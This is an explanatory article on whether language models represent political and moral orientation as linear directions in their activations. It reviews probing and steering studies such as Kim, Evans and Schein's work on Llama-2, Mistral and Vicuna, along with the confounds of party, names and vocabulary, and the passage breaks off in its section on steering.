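# Are political and moral orientation linearly represented inside language models?

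## What a linear representation is and how political and moral views are scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which interpretability researchers study to find out what information they hold. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) reported that three open chat models of about 7 billion parameters represent liberal and conservative viewpoints along a line in their activations, and that shifting the activations along this line makes the models' essays more liberal or more conservative. Other researchers have looked for moral concerns and cultural values in the same way.

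Researchers usually measure a model's political leaning by giving it a questionnaire. Kim and colleagues point to studies suggesting that multiple-choice questions can miss biases that appear when a model writes freely. A measurement taken from the activations could in principle detect such a leaning in any text the model writes, and might show whether further training had changed it. How far to trust the measurement depends on what "linearly represented" means and on whose viewpoint the activations reflect. The measurement also can't be better than the political or moral scores that researchers treated as correct.

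### From tokens to directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through 32 layers. Every layer computes an update from the vector and adds the update to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, layer ℓ does this:

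r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of contributions from many attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately, and researchers usually call its individual units the model's neurons. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher a token's total, the more likely it is to come next.

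Researchers can record an activation anywhere in this chain. Some record the whole residual stream, while Kim and colleagues recorded single attention heads. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of these heads, 32 in each layer. The choice of token also matters, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. The activation at the last token of a senator's name can therefore hold facts about the senator that the token alone lacks.

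A direction is a list as long as the activation, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Projecting an activation onto the direction means taking their dot product, which gives one number. Suppose an activation had three entries instead of 4,096, and let the direction be u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). For the activation a = (2, 5, 1) the projection is

0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

and for b = (−1, 5, −3) it is −0.6 + 0 − 2.4 = −3.0. If u ran from liberal to conservative, a would count as conservative and b as liberal. The middle entry would make no difference, however large it was. Adding 4u to b gives (1.4, 5, 0.2), whose projection is 1.0, and steering consists of additions like this one while the model generates text. Ablation removes the component along u: a − 2u = (0.8, 5, −0.6), which projects to zero.

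Researchers estimate the direction u from labelled examples. One method is to train a linear probe, a regression or classifier that finds the weights that best predict a label from the activation. Rescaling those weights gives u. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation of one class from that of another.

Researchers mostly compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. However, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that stretching or skewing the final-layer vectors, with a compensating change to the vocabulary vectors, can change the angles between concepts while leaving the output probabilities exactly the same. They proposed another rule for computing angles that, unlike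 ordinary cosine similarity, guarantees that concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of the person in it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea predates today's models. In 2013, researchers noticed that in a small language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the current popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

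Counterexamples have refuted the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features are directions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, another 2026 paper, concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

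For a concept such as political ideology, three claims need separate tests:

- Linear reading: a linear function of the activation predicts the concept as well as a non-linear function does.
- Influence: moving activations along the direction changes the output in the corresponding way.
- One direction suffices: a single projection carries everything the activation holds about the concept.

Kim and colleagues took linear reading as their working definition. Park and colleagues had already distinguished much the same three ideas, which they called measurement, intervention and subspace, and proved that they are connected under certain assumptions. But the proofs cover only the last layer. As Lee and colleagues note, experiments find political perspective easiest to read and steer in the middle layers, which the proofs don't cover. In those layers each claim needs its own evidence, because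 any of them can be true while another is false.

A linear probe can read a property from a direction that does not influence the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations at the last token of each name. Plain least-squares regression fitted its 8,000 examples best, with an error of 0.067 against 0.25 for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They then tested whether the model uses each probe's direction. For a person born in the 1920s, for example, they replaced the activation's component along the direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the 1980s. The model's error stayed at 13.7 with replacement along the least-squares direction, the same as with no replacement, but fell to 7.1 with replacement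 along the best ridge direction.

The least-squares probe failed because it pointed along directions in which the activations barely vary. Along each of the activations' uncorrelated principal directions, least squares sets the weight to the covariance with the label divided by the variance, so a small accidental covariance can produce a huge weight when the variance is tiny. Ridge regression limits these weights by adding a constant to the divisor. Here, testing on new people would have exposed the problem, because the probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, however, the least-squares probe predicted held-out data well but had no effect on the output.

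So a failed intervention may mean only that the probe found a poor direction, since Llama-2-7B does have a usable direction for birth year. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the same gap in a larger test covering six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint, yet in 43 of the 48 combinations adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions of equal length. Xun deliberately used a simple intervention, with one direction at one site, and a more elaborate one might have worked.

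Changing activations along a direction can also influence a model's output even when the concept cannot be read linearly from that direction. Emneby and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that an intervention can push activations to values that never occur naturally and so trigger pathways the model never otherwise uses. For instance, a direction that makes essays sound angrier might shift their apparent politics on immigration, even if it holds no information about ideology in normal use.

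Probes and steering can both work even when one direction isn't enough to represent a concept. Suppose a model represented economic and social views along two perpendicular directions. Probes could read both and steering could work along both, but no single number would locate a libertarian, who is right-wing on economics and permissive on social issues. Conversely, one direction can hold all the information about a concept even when a linear probe can't read the concept from it. Suppose three speakers have projections of −3, 0 and 3 on a left–right direction, and their political extremity is the absolute value of the projection, giving 3, 0 and 3. The best straight-line fit through those points is flat, so a linear probe on that projection would predict the same extremity for all three.

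Curved arrangements also make steering harder. On the weekday circle, adding the vector from Monday to Thursday to the activation for Thursday does not lead to Sunday, because the direction along the circle has changed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the standard method, which moves in a straight line between two activations, with one that follows the curved surface on which the activations lie.

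*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, explains what different methods can show. Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. Distributed alignment search looks for a small set of coordinates that flips the prediction when swapped between two inputs, which puts an upper limit on how many dimensions the effect needs. Erasure, a form of ablation, tests whether the concept can still be read from the model's activations once those dimensions are removed.

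Whether a probe finds a linear representation depends as much on the labels as on the probing method. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether each square was "black or white" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the model stores the board non-linearly. Lee and colleagues ask researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data for any claim, and to state whether it concerns how a representation forms or whether the model uses it. "A linear function of one head in layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat predicts the voting scores of the 116th Congress" meets this standard, and experiments could prove it wrong, whereas "Language models represent politics linearly" is too broad.

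### Whose politics the direction tracks

A "political direction" might track the viewpoint of the text being read, the speaker being simulated, the user, or the model itself, or a mixture of these. For example, a user might mention volunteering for a Republican campaign, paste in a Fox News editorial, and ask the model to answer it in the voice of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The editorial leans right, the simulated speaker leans left, and the user, as far as the model can infer, is conservative. The model also has a default lean, which is the viewpoint its own answers favour when nobody asks for a perspective. The represented perspective is the viewpoint of the text, speaker or persona being processed, and it can change from one sentence to the next.

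Most methods find a direction by varying only one of these things. Kim and colleagues' training prompts changed only the name of the lawmaker whose statement the model was to write. The prompts included no partisan text to read and no hint about the user, so the fitting did not constrain how the direction would respond to either. It may generalise to them, but confirming this would require further experiments.

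Probes also pick up attributes that correlate with the label. In Park and colleagues' example, the French texts in a collection are disproportionately about men, so a probe for French could also learn to detect gender to some extent. Among US lawmakers, ideology correlates with party, region and religion, so a probe trained to predict ideology from their names could be detecting any of these instead.

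A model's default lean is even harder to probe for. A regression needs variation to learn from, and the lean hardly varies within a single model under a fixed neutral prompt. The probe's intercept would absorb a constant lean. The lean could also arise after the probed layer, if later layers turned a neutral activation into liberal wording. Comparing several models, or one model before and after further training, provides the missing variation.

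Kim and colleagues' results show that a probe's reading can differ from the model's own lean. When a model wrote an essay on both sides of the abortion debate, the reading moved towards liberal during the pro-choice argument and towards conservative during the pro-life one. The model's default lean presumably did not change between paragraphs, so the probe was tracking the perspective being presented. For Mistral-7B, the readings over many policy essays suggested a conservative skew, yet raters placed the same model's unsteered statements on the liberal side of the midpoint. The prompts differed, and the probe's zero point may be in the wrong place. Either explanation is a reason not to treat a probe reading as the model's own opinion.

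A model's answers can also depend on the user's inferred identity, because models tend to produce answers that users want to hear, which is called sycophancy. If a model's answers are more conservative when the user is a conservative campaign volunteer, its default lean may not have changed.

### Scales that supply the labels

DW-NOMINATE, developed by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, scores US lawmakers from a record of their yea and nay votes on each bill. It places lawmakers and the possible outcomes of each vote in a common space and adjusts their positions to fit the record, assuming that a lawmaker is more likely to vote for the nearer outcome. The first dimension runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). In the slides for their paper, Kim, Evans and Schein cite an estimate that this dimension explains 83% of the variation in congressional voting.

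The score's main limit is that it measures votes rather than beliefs. Votes also depend on party discipline and on which bills the leadership brings to the floor. A left-wing member who rejects a compromise as too timid votes with conservatives who think it goes too far, and so looks more moderate. The score is also hard to use for probing because the parties barely overlap on it in recent Congresses. With two equally sized parties and no overlap, a predictor that uses only party membership and gives every member of a party the same value reaches a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true scores. If it instead orders the members within each party at random, it reaches 0.75. A probe can therefore achieve a high correlation by recognising party membership, without measuring finer differences in ideology.

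Media-slant ratings serve a similar purpose for news outlets. Ad Fontes Media has at least three analysts, including one each from the left, centre and right, rate individual articles, and averages the results into a score for the outlet. Kim and colleagues rescaled the scores of 400 outlets to run from −1 to 1. These ratings measure how slanted an outlet looks to American readers at a given time, and a single average hides the difference in slant between a newspaper's reporting and its opinion pages.

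Researchers can give a model a political questionnaire directly. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements with four possible answers and no neutral option. It gives two scores, one for economic left against right and one for libertarian against authoritarian social views. The 8values quiz has 70 statements and four axes: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. More axes can separate a free-market liberal from a religious conservative where one left–right score would not. Both are popular web quizzes without the validation record of an academic scale. They also record what a model picks when forced to choose, which may differ from what it writes unprompted.

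Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity; some versions add liberty. People answering its standard questionnaire rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgements of right and wrong and how much they agree with certain moral statements. Their answers give a score for each foundation. Care and fairness are called individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are called binding foundations because they hold groups together. In American surveys, liberals put much more weight on the individualizing foundations than on the binding ones, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. A model's direction for loyalty or sanctity may therefore overlap with its left–right direction because these views are correlated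 among people, rather than because of something specific to the model.

The theory's main weakness is that outside Western samples, answers to its questionnaire often fail to group into the five expected clusters. A later revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. Research on models has a further problem, because many researchers label texts by the foundation at stake, so that a story about a betrayed friend counts as loyalty. A direction found from such labels may show what a passage is about without showing whether its author, or the model, cares about loyalty.

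### Finding directions without labels

All of these scales require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. This second, smaller network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. It is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping most features at zero. People then inspect which texts activate a feature and give it a name. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, this method found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge. A feature called "conservative" still needs the same tests as a probe's direction, because its name comes from a person looking at examples. Researchers turned to this method because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described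 many of them as responding to mixtures of unrelated inputs, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into its activations than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that this is possible, since the number of features that remain linearly readable can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Work in late 2026 cast doubt on the case against single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in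 about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

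## Reading political orientation from activations

Kim and colleagues fitted their probes to members of the 116th United States Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021, before the September 2022 cutoff of Llama 2's pre-training data. Their list has 552 people: 449 from the House of Representatives (counting non-voting delegates and mid-term replacements), 102 from the Senate, and the president.

### From a name to a score

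Each prompt asked for a statement by one of these people, described as "a politician in the United States", and supplied the start of the reply, "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of this opening, just before the model would produce the statement, so they didn't need the statement itself.

The study used three open chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Each has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and each head outputs a list of 128 numbers. Vicuna is Llama 2 with further training on dialogue, so the three models come from only two pre-training runs.

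Every one of the 1,024 heads in a model got its own linear probe. The probe predicts the score of lawmaker i as θ · xᵢ, where xᵢ is the head's activation and θ is a list of 128 weights. Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

yᵢ is the lawmaker's real DW-NOMINATE score, so the first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors over the lawmakers. The second term penalizes large weights by adding the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ. Without it, 128 weights can fit a lot of noise in a few hundred examples. Kim and colleagues tried seven values of λ between 0 and 1,000 and chose 1. The choice matters little. Llama 2's best head reaches a correlation of 0.818 with no penalty, 0.854 at λ = 1 and 0.843 at λ = 1,000.

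To evaluate the probe, they split the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276, fitted the probe on one half and predicted the scores of the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They scored the predictions with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the lawmakers in exactly the right order from liberal to conservative and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

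The table gives the Spearman correlations they report. Every row except the last concerns lawmakers outside the half used for fitting.

| | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average prediction of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best head, cubed scores | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
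| Best head, scores passed through a sine | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Best head, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| 400 news outlets, same 32 heads, no refitting | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The best heads are in layer 15 of Llama 2, layer 16 of Mistral and layer 24 of Vicuna, but many or most of the heads in the middle layers reach about 0.8. Averaging the best 512 heads of Llama 2, half of all its heads, still gives 0.848. All heads in a layer read from the same residual stream, so once earlier layers have written information about a senator into it, many heads can use it.

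### How much the checks on linearity establish

Kim and colleagues also fitted a small neural network with one hidden layer to each head, to compare a non-linear probe with the linear one. The non-linear probe did slightly better on Vicuna, slightly worse on Mistral and about the same on Llama 2. The result therefore meets their definition of a linear representation, though 276 lawmakers may have been too few for the network to learn a non-linear pattern.

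Shuffling the labels tests whether 1,024 heads of 128 numbers each hold so much information that some probe will fit any labels at all. The heads don't, since the best correlation with shuffled labels is about 0.15, and the best of 1,024 useless probes should reach about 0.14 by chance with halves of this size.

The other two transformations distort the real scores. Cubing the scores preserves the order of the lawmakers but changes the spacing between them. The rank correlation therefore hardly changes, but a straight line fits worse, and the share of variance that the best heads explain (R²) falls from 0.82–0.83 to 0.60–0.63. This suggests that the activations match the original spacing better than the cubed spacing.

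For the sine test, the researchers replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the scores, and the correlation dropped to about 0.55. That is still far above chance, and party membership probably explains part of it. A Democrat at −0.4 is relabeled 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 is relabeled −0.96, so a probe that detects only party would still do fairly well on the scrambled labels.

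### Party or ideology

The same suspicion applies to the main result, since a probe that knows each lawmaker's party and otherwise guesses can already reach a rank correlation of 0.75. An illustrative calculation shows how much the real probes add to that. Suppose again that the two parties are equally large, and that the probe separates them perfectly. Write each lawmaker's rank as a number between 0 and 1. Ranks spread evenly over that interval have a variance of 1/12. The Democrats occupy the lower half, with an average rank of 1/4, and the Republicans the upper half, with an average of 3/4, so the gap between the parties contributes a variance of 1/16, or 0.75 of the total. The remaining 0.25 comes from differences within the parties, and the probe gets credit for it only in so far as it orders each party correctly. If r is the rank correlation within each party, then

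overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25r

Kim and colleagues report 0.87 for the 32 best heads of Llama 2, which implies a within-party correlation of 0.48. The Mistral and Vicuna ensembles imply 0.46 and 0.54. If scores within a party followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that the probe correctly picks the more conservative of two Republicans about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

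So on these assumptions the probe detects something beyond party, but not very precisely. The figure could be off in either direction. If the probe puts some lawmakers on the wrong side of the party line, it must order the rest better than the figure suggests to reach 0.87. The labels also make some left-wing Democrats look moderate, so a model that placed them according to their reputation would score lower. But a correlation within a party needn't come from ideology. Southern Republicans may vote differently from north-eastern ones, and a probe could pick up the region.

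R² doesn't help distinguish party from ideology. In another illustration, Democrats average −0.4 and Republicans 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party. The gap between the parties then contributes 0.45² = 0.2025 to the variance, and the differences within them contribute 0.15² = 0.0225. Predicting that each lawmaker has their party's average score would explain 90% of the variance, more than the 82 or 83% that the best heads explain.

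Measuring r directly would be better than inferring it, but Kim and colleagues report correlations only for the whole Congress. So does Nourji (2026), whose Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeats their experiment on newer models. Nourji lists analyses that control for party among the work still to be done. Measuring r wouldn't take much effort, because Kim and colleagues have published their code and data, and the predictions only need to be sorted by party before computing the correlation.

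### Remembered facts about named people

Kim and colleagues raise another objection to their own result. DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so they were probably in the models' pre-training data, and a prompt that contains little besides a name might only retrieve a stored score. Cross-validation can't rule this out, because the half of the lawmakers held out when fitting the probe were still in the pre-training data.

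They tested the objection on news outlets, which have no DW-NOMINATE scores. They gave the models 400 prompts naming American outlets, each ending in "[outlet] reported that", and applied the 32 best lawmaker probes with their weights unchanged. The predictions correlate with Ad Fontes Media's slant ratings at 0.72 to 0.80.

This rules out the idea that the probes read out a memorised table of voting scores. It also shows that the models represent the politics of lawmakers and media outlets along a shared direction to a considerable extent, because weights fitted to one would be useless for the other if the directions were unrelated.

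But the outlets are also named entities, and the models' training data repeatedly describes Fox News as conservative, just as it describes Elizabeth Warren as liberal. A probe that detected only "commonly described as right-wing" would pass the test without capturing anything more general about political views. The size of the correlation also doesn't show that the probe can make fine distinctions between outlets, since sorting them correctly into a left half and a right half and ordering each half at random would again give 0.75.

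Results for foreign parties are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues applied the Llama 2 probes to 411 parties from the Manifesto Project, which scores parties from left to right by their election programmes. The overall correlation is 0.53. It is 0.92 for New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 for Canada and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, all countries where people discuss politics largely in English, but it is weak or even negative for some other countries. The weaker correlations could mean that the models know less about those parties or that the parties don't line up along an American axis, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

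Nourji's thesis included a control to examine the role of the name itself. It used the same members of Congress, but the prompt asked the model to output only the name with its characters reversed. Although this task doesn't call for political information, the best heads still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores, with correlations of 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5 7B. With the political prompt, the correlations were 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833, respectively.

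Most of the signal therefore comes with the name, but the political prompt does add something. On the illustrative formula, 0.771 corresponds to almost no ordering within the parties, and the two values below 0.75 mean that the probes don't even separate the parties cleanly. The name-reversal task and the political prompts also differ in which heads are useful. Nourji ranked all heads by how well they predict ideology. The rankings for the 116th Congress and three Congresses from around 2000 correlate at 0.95 to 0.99, whereas those for the name-reversal task and the political prompts correlate at only 0.48 to 0.62.

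A probe may be able to predict a politician's party from their name because the model recognises the person, or only because of what the name suggests about anyone who has it. Many more of the women in the 116th Congress were Democrats than Republicans, so a probe that picked up gender from first names could do better than chance without any knowledge of Congress. Nourji suggests non-politicians' names as a further control, which would help separate these two explanations.

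If the model recognises the person, that isn't a flaw in the experiment. To write in a senator's voice, a model must retrieve the senator's politics from somewhere, and it would be odd if the activations didn't reflect them. The objection applies only to the stronger claim that the probe measures political views wherever they occur, including in text that mentions nobody.

### Text without names

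Kim and colleagues offer their essay readings as evidence for this stronger claim. In these readings, the lawmaker probes followed the model, token by token, from one side of a debate to the other. The essays they show name no lawmaker, so a probe that detected only names would have shown no visible pattern.

They present these essays as qualitative examples and leave a systematic evaluation to later work. An obvious next test would be whether the probe responds to the position a text takes or only to its vocabulary. In an ordinary essay, the conservative passage contains conservative vocabulary, so a probe that reacts to phrases like "pro-life" or "border security" would colour it correctly. A sentence such as "Those who call abortion murder are wrong" uses one side's words to argue for the other, so the probe's reading of it would be more informative than readings of additional balanced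 essays.

The readings also vary widely. Kim and colleagues collected 90 essays per model, ten on each of nine issues, and averaged the readings of each. Llama 2 and Vicuna averaged 0.054 and 0.048, near the middle of the scale, and Mistral averaged 0.143. The standard deviations were about 0.35 for Llama 2 and Vicuna and 0.65 for Mistral, on a scale where the most liberal and the most conservative members of Congress are at most 2 apart. Kim and colleagues interpret Mistral's larger spread as a greater diversity of perspectives. It could also be noise, because they fitted the probes at a single position in one fixed prompt and then applied them in the middle of running text.

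In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether probes fitted to text also work on images, using Qwen3-VL, which converts pictures into vectors and processes them in the same layers as text. Zhang fitted probes to lawmakers' names in the usual way, then showed the model 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress, asked it to describe each in a sentence, and averaged the probes' outputs over all parts of the image. These averages correlate with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores at 0.54. For 1,367 pictures that members posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation is 0.58.

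Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some of the faces, in which case the portrait identifies the person just as a name would. The Twitter pictures are harder to explain this way because they include crowds and graphics as well as people, although a campaign graphic may well have a name on it.

Zhang also accepts that the direction mixes ideology with party and with the recognition of well-known politicians, because DW-NOMINATE and party are so closely tied. Zhang argues that if one direction works for names, statements and pictures, the model has probably fused these attributes instead of storing them separately, so it makes little sense to ask which one the probe measures. That may be right, but a probe trained on labels in which party and ideology coincide would produce similar results even if the model kept them apart. As a test, Zhang proposes training a probe on party manifestos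 and checking whether it can sort politicians' names and portraits by party.

### Tweets by members of Congress

Training a probe on political text without the author's name avoids the problem of names. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 32-layer model from Meta, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. Tam then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, at each layer to predict whether the author was a Republican or a Democrat.

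Tam measured performance by the AUC, here the chance that a random Republican tweet gets a higher Republican score than a random Democratic one. It rises with depth:

- layers 0 to 4: 0.53 to 0.70
- layers 5 to 13: 0.67 to 0.89
- layer 14: above 0.92
- later layers: small fluctuations up to about 0.945

From layer 14 onwards, probes fitted on different parts of the data also point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.90 or higher.

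Tam concentrated on layer 18, which is deep enough for a stable direction and leaves enough later layers for steering to take effect. The headline AUC for this layer is 0.945, but the cross-validated AUC of 0.935 is the better figure because it scores only tweets outside the fitting data. The difference of means does much worse in the same test, at 0.715. The two parties' average scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart.

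Tam also asked the model which party each tweet's author belonged to, and it was correct for 64.4% of the tweets. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show.

The contrast is real but smaller than 0.945 against 64.4% suggests, because the first figure is an AUC and the second is an accuracy. If both parties' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 1.94 standard deviations would let the probe classify about 83% of tweets correctly, and an AUC of 0.935 would correspond to about 86%. A fair comparison is therefore roughly 85% against 64%.

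Tam attributes the gap partly to the many tweets that carry no partisan signal, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", and says they hurt accuracy but not AUC. In fact they lower both, by different amounts. Suppose a fifth of each party's tweets carry no signal and land exactly on the classifier's boundary, while the classifier separates the rest perfectly. Accuracy is then 90%, since the classifier guesses half of the tweets on the boundary correctly, and AUC is 0.98. But this can't account for the difference between 85% and 64%, because the probe and the direct question were tested on the same tweets.

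A more important difference is that the probe was trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets from the same group of politicians, while the model was given no examples. That many tweets are enough to learn which hashtags Democrats used in this period and which slogans Republicans used. A fairer comparison would give the model labelled examples in its prompt, or train a simple classifier on word counts and see how close it gets to the probe's AUC of 0.935. Tam reports neither. If word counts did nearly as well, the probe's high AUC would be due more to the wording of congressional tweets than to Llama.

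An early layer would perform poorly even if the words alone were enough to identify the party, because the vector at the last token contains information about the rest of the tweet only after attention has brought it in. The early layers' poor results therefore don't support Tam's interpretation that surface vocabulary carries little of the signal.

### Authors, topics and style

Author identity may also confound the tweet results. Each politician wrote many tweets, so if a random split puts some of a senator's tweets in the fitting data and others in the test data, the probe can score well by identifying the senator from mentions of a home state, pet causes or habitual sign-offs. The standard remedy is to keep all of one person's tweets on the same side of the split. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention such a rule, so the AUC could be lower than 0.935 for politicians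 whose tweets weren't in the fitting data. Kim and colleagues don't have this problem, because each lawmaker appears only once in their data.

Topic is harder to remove. If Republicans post more about the border and Democrats more about voting rights, a topic detector will predict party even if it doesn't detect their opinions on either issue. The opposition party also attacks the president more often, and which party was in opposition changed between 2016 and 2023. One feature Tam found in the direction responds to Republican criticism of the administration, which depends partly on who held the White House. To separate stance from topic, a researcher could compare tweets from both parties about the same bill, or test the probe on years outside the training period.

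Ordinary vocabulary also reveals a writer's party. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) examined which words let language models guess a writer's politics when the conversation isn't about politics. Besides words like "tax" and "abortion", these included "Tesla" in talk about cars, "boomer" in talk about entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in talk about music. The models' guesses didn't simply follow how often each side uses a word, which is some evidence that the models do more than count words. But such cues still indicate whom a writer associates with rather than what the writer believes.

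Zhang found the same kind of association in pictures. When applied to 25,000 stock photographs with no political labels, the lawmaker probes gave conservative readings for open countryside, herds of cattle, cowboys and petrol stations, and liberal readings for dense cities, diverse crowds, public transport and Pride symbols. Zhang treats this as exploration, not measurement. Still, it shows how such a probe could mislead someone who used it as a monitor. The probes gave conservative readings for photographs of cattle even though these express no political view, so a model that wrote a neutral guide to cattle farming might also register as conservative.

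Tam's labels record only party, so they also can't distinguish party from ideology. Tam acknowledges this and names ideology as a neighbouring concept for later work. The tweets could still provide a good test if the probe's scores were averaged for each politician and correlated with DW-NOMINATE within each party. If a direction trained only on party labels placed moderate Republicans closer to the Democrats, that would be better evidence of a graded political scale than any of the whole-Congress correlations.

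It is also unknown whether Tam's direction is the same as the one from Kim and colleagues. Tam's comes from the residual stream at the end of a finished text, while the other comes from single attention heads just before a named person speaks, and the two were found in different models. Running the tweet probe on prompts with lawmakers' names, and the name probe on tweets, within one model would settle the question.

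### Other and newer models

The finding has held up well across small open models. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2b. Nourji reproduced their Llama 2 figure of 0.854 exactly and got a higher one, 0.881, for Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the experiment with the three Congresses that sat between 1999 and 2005 gave 0.80 to 0.87 across three models. The result therefore doesn't depend on politicians who were in the news shortly before the models' training, though these aren't independent confirmations, since many members served in several of those Congresses. Probes for members of the European Parliament do worse, at 0.42 to 0.67.

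The best layer for probing is less consistent across studies. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) probed the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B and reached its highest accuracy, 0.90, in layer 30 of 32. Layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also had heads above 0.80. Tam's AUC in the same model was above 0.92 by layer 14 and remained above it in later layers. Political information is therefore probably available through most of the second half of the network, and the best layer depends on the data and on what the researcher probes.

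None of the text models in these experiments has more than 8 billion parameters, and Nourji notes that the models people use for political questions tend to be much larger. There is little reason to expect probes to fail on them. A larger model was presumably trained on more text about obscure members of the House, which should make their scores easier to predict from their names. But a higher correlation on the same 552 names would come from better knowledge of individual politicians, and wouldn't show that the direction had become more general.

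## Steering political text and what it shows about cause

Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use when generating text, so evidence about cause has to come from steering and ablation. Several groups have steered the politics of small open chat models, and the text has usually shifted as intended. Whether this shows that the political direction causes the text's slant depends on how strongly they steered and what else changed. It also depends on what happens when the model is steered in an unrelated direction or the political direction is removed.

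### Adding and removing a direction

Kim and colleagues steer with the weights of their lawmaker probes. At each token the model generates, they take the output x of a chosen attention head and replace it with

x + ασθ

where θ is the head's list of 128 probe weights, σ estimates the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α is a strength that the researcher sets. Positive values of α should make the text more conservative and negative values more liberal. They do this at the K heads whose probes predict ideology best, with K between 16 and 96.

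A matrix Q converts a head's output from 128 numbers to 4,096 before the output joins the residual stream. Because Q(x + ασθ) = Qx + ασQθ, the intervention adds the same vector, ασQθ, to the residual stream at every generated token, whatever the text is about. Tam adds a vector directly to the residual stream at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, with a length 15 to 30% of the activation's. Adding a vector 20% as long as an activation, at right angles to it, turns the activation by about 11 degrees.

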